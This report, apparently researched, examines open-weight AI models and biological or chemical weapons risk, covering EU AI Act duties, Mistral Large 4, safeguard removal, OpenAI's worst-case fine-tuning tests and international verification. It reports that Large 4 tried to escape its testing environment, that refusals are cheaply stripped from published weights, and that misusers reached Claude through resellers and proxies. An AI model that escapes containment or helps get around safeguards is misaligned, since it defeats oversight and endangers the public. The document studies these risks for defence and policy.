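A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the computing used, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify it, including after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. This power could apply to a model with unusual skill in virology that China's draft tests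 could miss.

The amount of computing used to train a model measures effort, so it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. But a developer can estimate it before training begins, before there is a model to test. The Act's preamble says early notice is especially important for models that a company plans to release openly, because the rules may be harder to enforce afterward.

### The Code's safety chapter

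The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet these duties. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that the code is voluntary and that the Commission has confirmed it is adequate for this purpose. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

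The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must consider whether a model would make an attack significantly easier or more damaging.

The company first works out how someone might misuse the model, then tests it with methods such as expert questioning, red-teaming and studies of how much it helps people. Testers must try to draw out the model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could. In most cases, independent outsiders must also evaluate the model. The company then compares the results with risk levels it defined in advance, allows a safety margin, and may proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report explaining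 its reasoning.

The company proposes its own acceptable level of risk. The Code sets no limit on how much a model may help with a pathogen, so two signatories could reach different decisions about similar models, although the AI Office can challenge either decision.

The chapter allows companies to publish weights but adjusts several duties:

- Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model.
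- The company must protect the weights from theft until it publishes them. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.
- Monitoring continues after release. A publisher without usage logs can still collect reports from users and watch public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse.

The first of these is the most demanding for an open-weight developer. A refusal that users can easily remove should count for little in the assessment, so a company whose model gives serious help with weapons would need a more durable safeguard or would have to keep the weights private. The reporting deadline is more lenient, since a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim report when it releases a model and the full report up to 15 working days later. That delay is tolerable for a hosted service, but thousands of people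 could have copies of an open-weight model by then.

The Code also covers responsibility for risk within each company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these commitments, describes separate responsibilities for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. At Mistral, this should mean that the people who want to release a model are not the only ones who judge whether it is safe.

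Mistral signed the Code in 2025, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other large Chinese publishers were not among the initial signatories. Several of the most important open-weight developers were therefore not signed up to the safety chapter at the start, though the Act applies to them when they place a model on the EU market.

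### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties that began a year earlier. It can demand documents and test a model itself, through an API or with deeper access such as the source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or obstructing an evaluation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

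A developer does not need the Commission's approval to publish weights, even if the model has systemic risk. Press coverage of Mistral's Large 4 mentions no Commission action against the company, but the Commission can ask a company for documents without announcing it.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral announced Large 4, nicknamed "le Chonk", on 6 October 2026, and at first people could use it only through Mistral's service. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company published the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October. The release included a compressed version that runs on four advanced Nvidia chips, which a small organisation could rent.

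Mistral has not made clear whether Large 4 took more than 10^25 operations to train, but the published details allow a rough estimate. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 to 52 billion of them at a time. By the method used earlier for DeepSeek's V3, it would cross the threshold after about 32 to 34 trillion tokens of training data. That is more than twice V3's total but less than the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for its Qwen 3 models in 2025.

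The other estimate is based on the hardware Mistral used to train Large 4, which was 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, each capable of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a common level of precision. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, they would have reached 10^25 operations in about a month, or in about two months at 20%. Training a flagship model commonly takes that long, and the total also includes the reinforcement learning that followed. Large 4 therefore probably exceeds the threshold.

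If so, Mistral must notify the Commission and meet the full set of safety duties. Mistral lists both Large 3 and its April 2026 model, Medium 3.5, as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. Large 3 was trained on a cluster with roughly a third of the computing power of Large 4's, so its label is weak evidence of how the company should classify Large 4.

Mistral had outsiders test the model before publishing it. It gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and "state authorities" a version with fewer restrictions and more cyber capability. Its announcement did not name the authorities. Cybernews reported that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that the company had expected and prevented this.

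The model also received three more weeks of reinforcement learning in that time, which raised its score on a test of programming in a terminal from 28% to 41%. Results from the preview might therefore understate what the published version can do, unless the testers repeated their tests on the final weights.

At release, Mistral highlighted one safety result, an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cyber requests, compared with 94% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 87% for GLM-5.3. This result applies to the model as shipped and doesn't measure help with pathogens or nerve agents, or how the model behaves after a user removes the refusals. Mistral also warns that the protections on its API do not automatically carry over to copies that customers host themselves, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

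Press reports on the release mention no evaluation of biological or chemical weapons assistance. One may exist unpublished, because signatories to the Code must send the full safety report to the AI Office but must publish a summary only when that is necessary to manage the risk. There is also some reason to expect the preview to add little to the help existing models already provide, since it scored 38 in independent tests of general ability, behind at least five Chinese open-weight models, the best of which scored 46. But it could still be unusually strong in biology.

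Mistral's wider record makes it harder to trust the company on safety. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaign group, ranked it last of nine developers for managing AI risks. Mistral told AFP that the ranking penalised open-weight models, whose users can build controls for their own needs. That explains only part of the result, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI also publish weights and ranked higher. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said Mistral had not answered its questionnaire, so the low score may partly reflect the missing answers. Mistral said it complied with the AI Act.

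Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described the American safety debate as a cover for his rivals' negligence and said that Mistral would not slow down. He had some grounds for the charge, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed serious containment failures that summer. But the charge gives no information about how Mistral tests its own models for weapons assistance.

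### What Brussels can and cannot supervise

The Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a French minister cannot excuse Mistral from an evaluation or cancel a fine, however much the government has invested in the company. American and Chinese developers have no comparable supervisor above their national governments.

The Commission, however, also wants Europe to have strong AI companies, and ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* mentions EU funding for European data centres. France can press its case through the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, as it did in 2023. Still, the Commission answers to 27 countries, most of which have no leading AI developer to protect. Mistral can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

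The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the French armed forces fine-tune a Mistral model for their own use, the Commission has no authority over the resulting system. France's promise not to help others obtain weapons still applies, but there may be nobody outside the government to check that France keeps it.

The rules leave a larger gap for altered copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model at the threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly what DeepSeek needed to train V3 from scratch. Someone who removes Large 4's refusals would use a tiny fraction of this and would not take on the Act's duties for model providers. The limit keeps the AI Office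 from having to supervise thousands of harmless derivatives, but it also excludes most of the dangerous ones.

If the Commission learned in December that an altered Large 4 could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, it could order Mistral to stop distributing the original and could fine the company if it had broken the rules. The Commission could not recall the copies people had downloaded since 29 October. The best time to act would have been before that date, but the Commission had only the 23 days of the public preview, when Mistral was still training the model.

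## How much weapons help can open-weight models give, and do safeguards last?

The strongest open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on most published tests, and the refusals their developers train into them rarely last. It is far less certain how much such a model would help someone who wanted to make a weapon. The only randomised laboratory trial published so far used models from mid-2025 and found no clear effect.

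Nearly all the published evidence concerns biology or cyberattacks, and much less covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. For nuclear weapons, at least, the main obstacle is obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium, rather than understanding how to build the weapon.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models take about four months to match the leading closed models in overall capability. It measures capability with an index that combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The index mostly reflects skills such as mathematics and programming, so it cannot show how long a particular dangerous ability takes to reach open-weight models.

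The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has directly measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyberattack capability. Its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The gap was wider on longer attacks. In one simulated company network, a model had to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which the institute thought would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a little under seven months earlier.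 DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a mid-range Claude model that was seven months older.

The open models were also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while the open model V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with V4-Pro, which might offset some of its weakness.

The estimate could be off in either direction. UK AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably understated their ability slightly. But it used only a few simulated networks, and none had defenders trying to stop the attack. UK AISI published the analysis before it could test Kimi K3. It also warned that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

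The institute warned, with good reason, against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. A developer can check automatically whether a model has broken into a test computer, and can use thousands of such exercises for training. Nobody can check a laboratory procedure that way, and some of the relevant knowledge is not online. The lag in biology could be longer or shorter than the lag in cyberattacks.

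Other evidence supports the finding that open models are getting better at hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests of the model on self-contained technical problems, multi-stage attacks and research on real targets. It did best on the self-contained problems. In August 2026, Z.AI said it would hold back the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave defenders some warning but little time to repair software that banks and hospitals already use.

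Distillation may help keep the lag short. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to help train its Qwen models. The company also says that, in its own research, a model distilled from a leading one could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. It adds that Claude's safeguards did not carry over to the new model. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the research. If the finding is right, a developer could publish a model with dangerous skills that it never tried to teach and had no reason to look for.

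### Tests in biology

RAND, an American research organisation, tested several open-weight models for biological risk in 2026. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, told a RAND interviewer that the open-weight models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of the leading models. She added that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path to an attack. Her team's tests cover parts of that path because nobody has a good way to test all of it.

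The campaign group SaferAI similarly found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyberattack tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison.

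For a model with published weights, test results on skill matter more than refusal rates, because a highly skilled model that refuses harmful requests becomes dangerous once somebody alters it to remove its refusals. A model with little skill in virology gives little help even if it answers every question.

Measuring that skill has become harder because leading models now answer many of the older test questions correctly. To address this, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that examination boards use to compare questions. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the ability of the person or model and b is the difficulty of the question. If θ is far above b for every model, they will nearly always answer correctly, and the question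 can't be used to tell which model is stronger. Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks had become too easy in this way, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

Some of the most sensitive abilities belong to specialised software, such as protein-design programs, rather than chatbots. These programs usually need an expert user. Lee, Worland and colleagues found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026) that AI agents, which are models that operate other software, could manage initial interactions with such programs. This could lower the expertise a person needs, but it does not show that an agent can design anything dangerous. Lee and colleagues called for tests of that ability. Many of these programs are also open. Guerra said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*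 (2026) that open-source biological tools and data, including those from universities, concerned her more than those of drug companies, which already restrict access.

### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, February 2026) directly tested whether AI models help people do laboratory work, which is different from answering examination questions. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had to rely on the internet. Everyone attempted the same laboratory tasks, which together represented the skills involved in producing a virus. The researchers set out their analysis in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

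Of the 77 people who could use AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who could not use it (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the completion rate.

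The individual tasks gave more data and slightly favoured the AI group, which had a higher success rate on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, though this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. By pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

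Models seem to have helped more with planning than with laboratory work. In a separate 2025 trial, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders scored plans written with Claude Opus 4 about 2.5 times as high as plans written with only the internet, though even a good plan leaves most of the difficult work to do.

Hong and colleagues' result is the best evidence available about what novices could do with AI in 2025, and it should reassure people who assumed that models with high benchmark scores would enable beginners to do a virologist's work. It is much weaker evidence about December 2026. If open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months, they matched the general ability of the trial's models around the end of 2025. Developers have published several stronger generations since, and people have had more practice using them. No comparable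 trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

The trial also leaves out experts. A trained virologist needs no help growing cells but might benefit from a model that can work out why an experiment failed or search a large literature quickly. That benefit could be smaller than a novice's, because the expert already knows more, or more dangerous, because the expert is closer to succeeding.

### Misuse that a company could see

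Some evidence about experts comes from records of how scientists use AI. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes the chikungunya case and four other research projects that could help develop biological weapons.

In one case, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. They exchanged thousands of messages about study design, data analysis and the scientific literature. Anthropic's classifier blocks this kind of work on the company's stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among its weakest. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and that a better model would have given much more.

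The company's controls did less in a case involving orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The classifier did not intervene because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity.

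The classifier caught the chikungunya application, and account details exposed the orthopoxvirus work. The account used for that work had a randomly generated email address, and investigators traced its operator's logins to proxy servers that a group of banned accounts had also used. They then learned from stored conversations what the scientists were doing and who was paying for it. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

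The cases are good evidence that capable scientists in sensitive programmes want help from leading models and will go to some trouble to get it. Anthropic does not present the cases as proof that anyone is about to build a weapon with Claude's help. It did not measure how much faster the scientists worked, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its monitoring is useful. With a strong open-weight model, scientists would not need the resellers, proxies and false identities they used to reach Claude, and so would not leave the traces that investigators followed.

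Anthropic's evaluations in 2025 clearly showed that Claude could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models, and it has put stricter limits on them. Open-weight models that reach the same level will not have similar limits unless their developers can build ones that still work after the weights are published.

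### Can a safeguard survive publication?

Refusals trained into open-weight models generally do not survive attempts to remove them. Guerra said that her team at RAND found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from the models it tested, and that many capable actors could do the same.

Refusals are fragile because they leave the model's dangerous knowledge intact. Filtering the training data is meant to keep that knowledge out from the start. Before training, software searches the documents for signs of dangerous content, a classifier examines the suspicious ones, and the developer removes those that fail. The model learns ordinary biology from the rest. An attacker who removes all the model's refusals still can't get the knowledge that was filtered out from it.

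The fullest public test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. They then tested the models' knowledge related to biological threats, using questions that stand in for more dangerous material. The filtered models scored much lower on these questions and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

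They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (roughly 225 million words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after ordinary training. A well-funded attacker could still afford the computing, since 300 million tokens is a tiny fraction of the 550 billion used in the original training. A small group might find it harder to gather that much relevant text.

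Filtering failed when a question came with documents containing the missing facts, because the model could read them and use them in its answer. Search tools can have the same effect. O'Brien and colleagues found that an additional safeguard, designed to disrupt the model's processing of dangerous subjects, made it harder to get answers this way, but none of the combinations they tried withstood every attack. They recommended using several defences together.

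Filtering is therefore most useful for information that is difficult to find. A model with a search tool can retrieve a fact from an open journal even if it was filtered out of the training data. But if the information is scattered across obscure sources, a filtered model can't supply it from memory, and a novice may not know what to look for. Filtering also does less to limit a model's general reasoning, so a large model might work out some of what is missing from the ordinary biology it has learned. Tests on models with 6.9 billion parameters can't settle whether this would happen, since the largest open-weight models now have more than 300 times as many.

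Later results are mixed. In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that filtering reduced a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's score above chance. It did no noticeable damage to other skills. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, had more success by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing. The effect grew with model size, though even their largest model was small by current standards.

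Evidence from a specialised biological model is less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. In late 2025, James Black and colleagues reported that further training restored some of the missing ability. A model of this kind may need much less additional data than a chatbot to regain such abilities.

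Filtering also makes models less useful for some scientific research. A hospital or vaccine laboratory that wants to run a model on its own machines would get one that knows less about dangerous viruses. A developer could keep a fuller version for approved researchers, but it would have to host that version or trust every recipient to keep the weights secure.

Guerra thinks tamper-resistant safeguards would be ideal but is unsure whether anyone will achieve them. Until someone does, a careful developer has to assume that users will remove the model's refusals, and has to test what the model can do without them.

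### OpenAI's worst-case tests

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. The company's researchers acted as a skilled and well-resourced attacker. They produced versions of the larger model that did not refuse requests and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They also let the biology version search the web, which matters because OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biological material out of the training data. They then compared the altered versions with other companies' open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025.

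OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3 to judge its absolute level of danger. The company's internal rules define a "High" level of capability in biology, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below this level, and the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3. The company concluded that gpt-oss would not reach "High" even if a determined attacker altered it.

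Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to assess its marginal uplift. If someone could already download a model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot that was nearly as good at biology, withholding gpt-oss would protect very little. They found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models but did not substantially advance them. Both results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

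This was a much more demanding test than asking whether a model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI had more computing power, better training methods and more knowledge of the model than almost any attacker would have, so its estimate was probably high for the time. But the estimate reflected only the tools and data of 2025. An attacker can keep the weights and try again with better tools and data, like the hobbyist who retrained Fjellmark's model on notes that the government laboratory had never seen. The tests also measured how well the model answered questions and completed tasks on a computer, so the results do not show what a person could have done in a laboratory.

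The argument from marginal uplift depends on what other companies have already released. One developer's careless release makes the next developer's model look safer, and small increases can accumulate from one release to the next. The absolute comparison does not have this weakness, but it became harder for a strong model to pass in July 2025, a few weeks before gpt-oss came out, when OpenAI began treating a closed product, ChatGPT agent, as "High" in biology as a precaution. An open-weight model that matched ChatGPT agent could not have relied on the absolute comparison.

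Few developers seem to have tested their models as thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation approaches for the particular risks of open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Developers may have run further tests without publishing them, but other companies and governments could not rely on tests they had not seen.

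### Materials, skill and organisation

The best argument that open-weight models add little danger is that lack of information was never the main obstacle. Someone who wants a biological weapon must obtain materials, make the agent, confirm that it works, put it in a form that can spread and release it without being caught. A chatbot cannot supply the laboratory or the practical skill this takes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own facilities, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, after an expensive effort that fell far short of its ambitions.

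The trial by Hong and colleagues fits this argument, since over 90% of participants in both groups failed to complete the core tasks. Anthropic's cases fit it too, because the people best placed to use a model's advice were professional scientists with laboratories. Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that most dangerous thresholds had "not yet been crossed". On this view, governments would gain more from controlling materials and watching for outbreaks than from restricting software that millions of people use for ordinary work.

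Critics reply that people overestimate the skill barrier. Biologists often describe laboratory skill as tacit knowledge, which a person learns by practice and can't easily get from written instructions. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this idea. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes succeed without the background experts would expect. It is weaker evidence about viruses, because they are living systems and harder to work with. Also, nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up.

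AI could also reduce the need for a large organisation. Aum had to recruit chemists and biologists, any of whom might have made a mistake or talked to the police. A model that can plan experiments, interpret results and operate design software could replace some of them. Tests by Lee and colleagues suggest that agents are at an early stage with biological software, but this work requires no physical skill, so the usual barriers do least to prevent it.

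Access to materials is the strongest of the three barriers for a small group, and it depends least on the information a model can provide. A group that cannot buy the right DNA or chemicals cannot proceed, however good its advice. But this barrier is only as strong as suppliers' checks, which vary from country to country.

None of the three barriers does much to stop a state. Anthropic argues that leading models could speed up state weapons programmes, and cites the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain active offensive programmes in biological and chemical weapons. Guerra agrees that model safeguards would not slow a sophisticated state programme, though they might stop a lone actor. A rich state could train its own model or steal one. A poorer state with scientists and laboratories but no advanced AI industry has more to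 gain from freely available weights, and helping such a state is what the older weapons treaties most clearly forbid.

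## Which claims of compliance could a state prove to others?

A government that promotes open-weight models could offer other governments assurances about help with weapons, ranging from a statement about its own officials to a guarantee about everyone who downloads a model. No treaty requires such an assurance, and no state appears to have issued one. The table lists five possible certificates, as the hypothetical state of Norland might word them.

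| Certificate | What Norland would state | Main evidence | Who could check it | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | We do not ourselves help anyone obtain these weapons | Laws, orders to officials, records of exports and spending | Foreign intelligence services, courts, whistleblowers | One official or contractor who helped on the state's behalf |
| Testing | We tested every covered model before its release | Dated test reports that identify the exact file | Any government that can download the models and see the reports | A covered model with no report, or a report on a different file |
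| Capability limit | Each model fell below an agreed limit | Test scores, including scores for altered versions | Any government with a competent testing body | A repeatable result above the limit |
| No marginal uplift | No model added to the help already available | Comparisons with earlier models, trials with people | The same governments, if they also have the earlier models | A task that people can do with the new model but not with older ones |
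| Outcome | Nobody obtains weapons help from our models | Only the absence of known cases | Nobody, fully | One confirmed case |

The certificates are ordered only roughly from weakest to strongest. A model can exceed an agreed limit and still add nothing to what is already available, if rivals have published models that are just as good. It can also add a little while staying under the limit.

### Proving that officials have not helped

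To support a certificate of abstention, Norland can produce its laws, its instructions to ministries and laboratories, and its records of exports and grants. These documents show what officials are supposed to do. Proving more is hard because, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains, a state can easily prove that something exists by producing it but has great difficulty proving that something does not exist. Even if Norland opens a laboratory to foreign visitors and accounts for everyone who works there, another team elsewhere in the country could be training a model for a friendly militia.

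States have accepted an unverified promise of this kind before. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. According to Harack and colleagues, this is partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously, and partly because inspectors who could tell defensive research from offensive research would also have seen biotechnology companies' trade secrets. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

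People may be the best source of evidence about AI as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, lists whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among the methods that states could use soonest, because they need little new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A weapons programme the size of the Soviet one gives investigators many chances to find a source, but fine-tuning a published model for a militia might take a handful of people a few weeks, so far fewer people could reveal it.

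Publication also makes physical evidence ambiguous. If police find one of Norland's closed models on a militia's server, somebody must have stolen it or handed it over, and Norland would have to explain how it got there. If they find Fjellmark's published model, they can't tell whether Norland was involved, because anyone could have downloaded it. An intelligence officer who wanted to help the militia could recommend a published model and explain how to use it without transferring any file. Open weights therefore make it harder to support an accusation against a state, whether or not the accusation is true.

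### Matching the report to the file

A certificate of testing is the easiest of the five to prove, largely because the model's weights are published. When Norland's laboratory tests a model, it can calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if any number in the file changes. The laboratory sends the hash to other governments before the release. Once Fjellmark publishes the model, any of those governments can download it, repeat the calculation and confirm that the laboratory had the same file on the date it claimed. They can't do this for a closed model because they don't have access to the file.

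A hash would reveal changes like those to Mistral Large 4, which was trained for three more weeks between its public preview and the publication of its weights. Norland's laboratory would have to test the final version or admit that it had tested a different one. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change to a model's training, architecture, tools or form of release, but the hash detects only changes to the weights. If Fjellmark later supplies software that lets the same model search the web and run experiments by itself, the model becomes more useful to an attacker, but its hash stays the same.

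The certificate refers to every covered model, so the governments need to agree which models are covered. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, far too many to test. Most existing rules identify the important ones by the amount of computing used to train them. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own computing figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

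Outsiders can check part of the training compute figure for an open-weight model. Anyone with the file can count the model's parameters, but the usual estimate of compute also depends on the number of training tokens, which the file does not record. A company that wanted to avoid a test could understate that number, and other governments would have trouble proving that it had.

The certificate's main weakness is that even a bad test would satisfy it. Norland could ask the model twenty easy questions with its refusals in place, file a report and truthfully certify that it had tested the model. Casper and colleagues say that researchers have not yet established standard procedures for testing altered versions of a model, and warn that this gap encourages developers to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations. Other governments would want to read the reports, and any that distrusted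 the reports would want to run their own tests.

### Testing another country's model

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a country that evaluates another country's model must confirm that it has the right model, keep the process secure for both sides, and use tests that work. The first two are very hard for a closed model, because the developer does not want to share its weights and the testers do not want to share their questions. One proposed solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved and would keep each side's secrets from the other. Current chips, however, may not withstand an attack by a determined state.

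A claim about what a model can do is much easier to check when the weights are public. Foreign testers can download the file, identify it by its hash, and run it in their own building on their own questions without telling anyone. They can also remove its refusals and train it further, which the developer of a closed model would rarely allow. CAISI and UK AISI did not need Beijing's agreement to test Chinese models.

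Making the tests work is still hard. Even developers struggle to understand or predict how their own models behave, according to a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises. Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, which carried one. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from the missile's canister.

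No physical measurement, like the neutron counts used in nuclear inspections, can show whether a model gives too much help with weapons. States would have to define the limit by a test and agree on the questions, the tools the model may use, how much further training the testers may give it, and the score that counts as too high. Leading models often score close together, so small differences in these conditions could easily lead two honest laboratories to opposite results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such close scores in OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss. On questions about the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that biological work requires, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models were within five points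 of the estimated score of human experts.

### What 300 clean results prove

Suppose Norland's testers draw 300 prompts at random from a large collection of dangerous requests and give them to Fjellmark's model as released. They count any usable help as a failure, and they find none. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.0099, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit.

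A failure rate of 1% is not very reassuring for a model that people can run at home, because they can ask it as often as they like. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one failure about 63% of the time. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts the testers sampled. If the 300 prompts are rewordings of ten basic questions, they provide little more evidence than ten trials. Attackers also look for prompts that work rather than choosing them at random. Finally, the result holds only for the model as released. A fine-tuned version has an unknown failure rate and has to be tested from the beginning.

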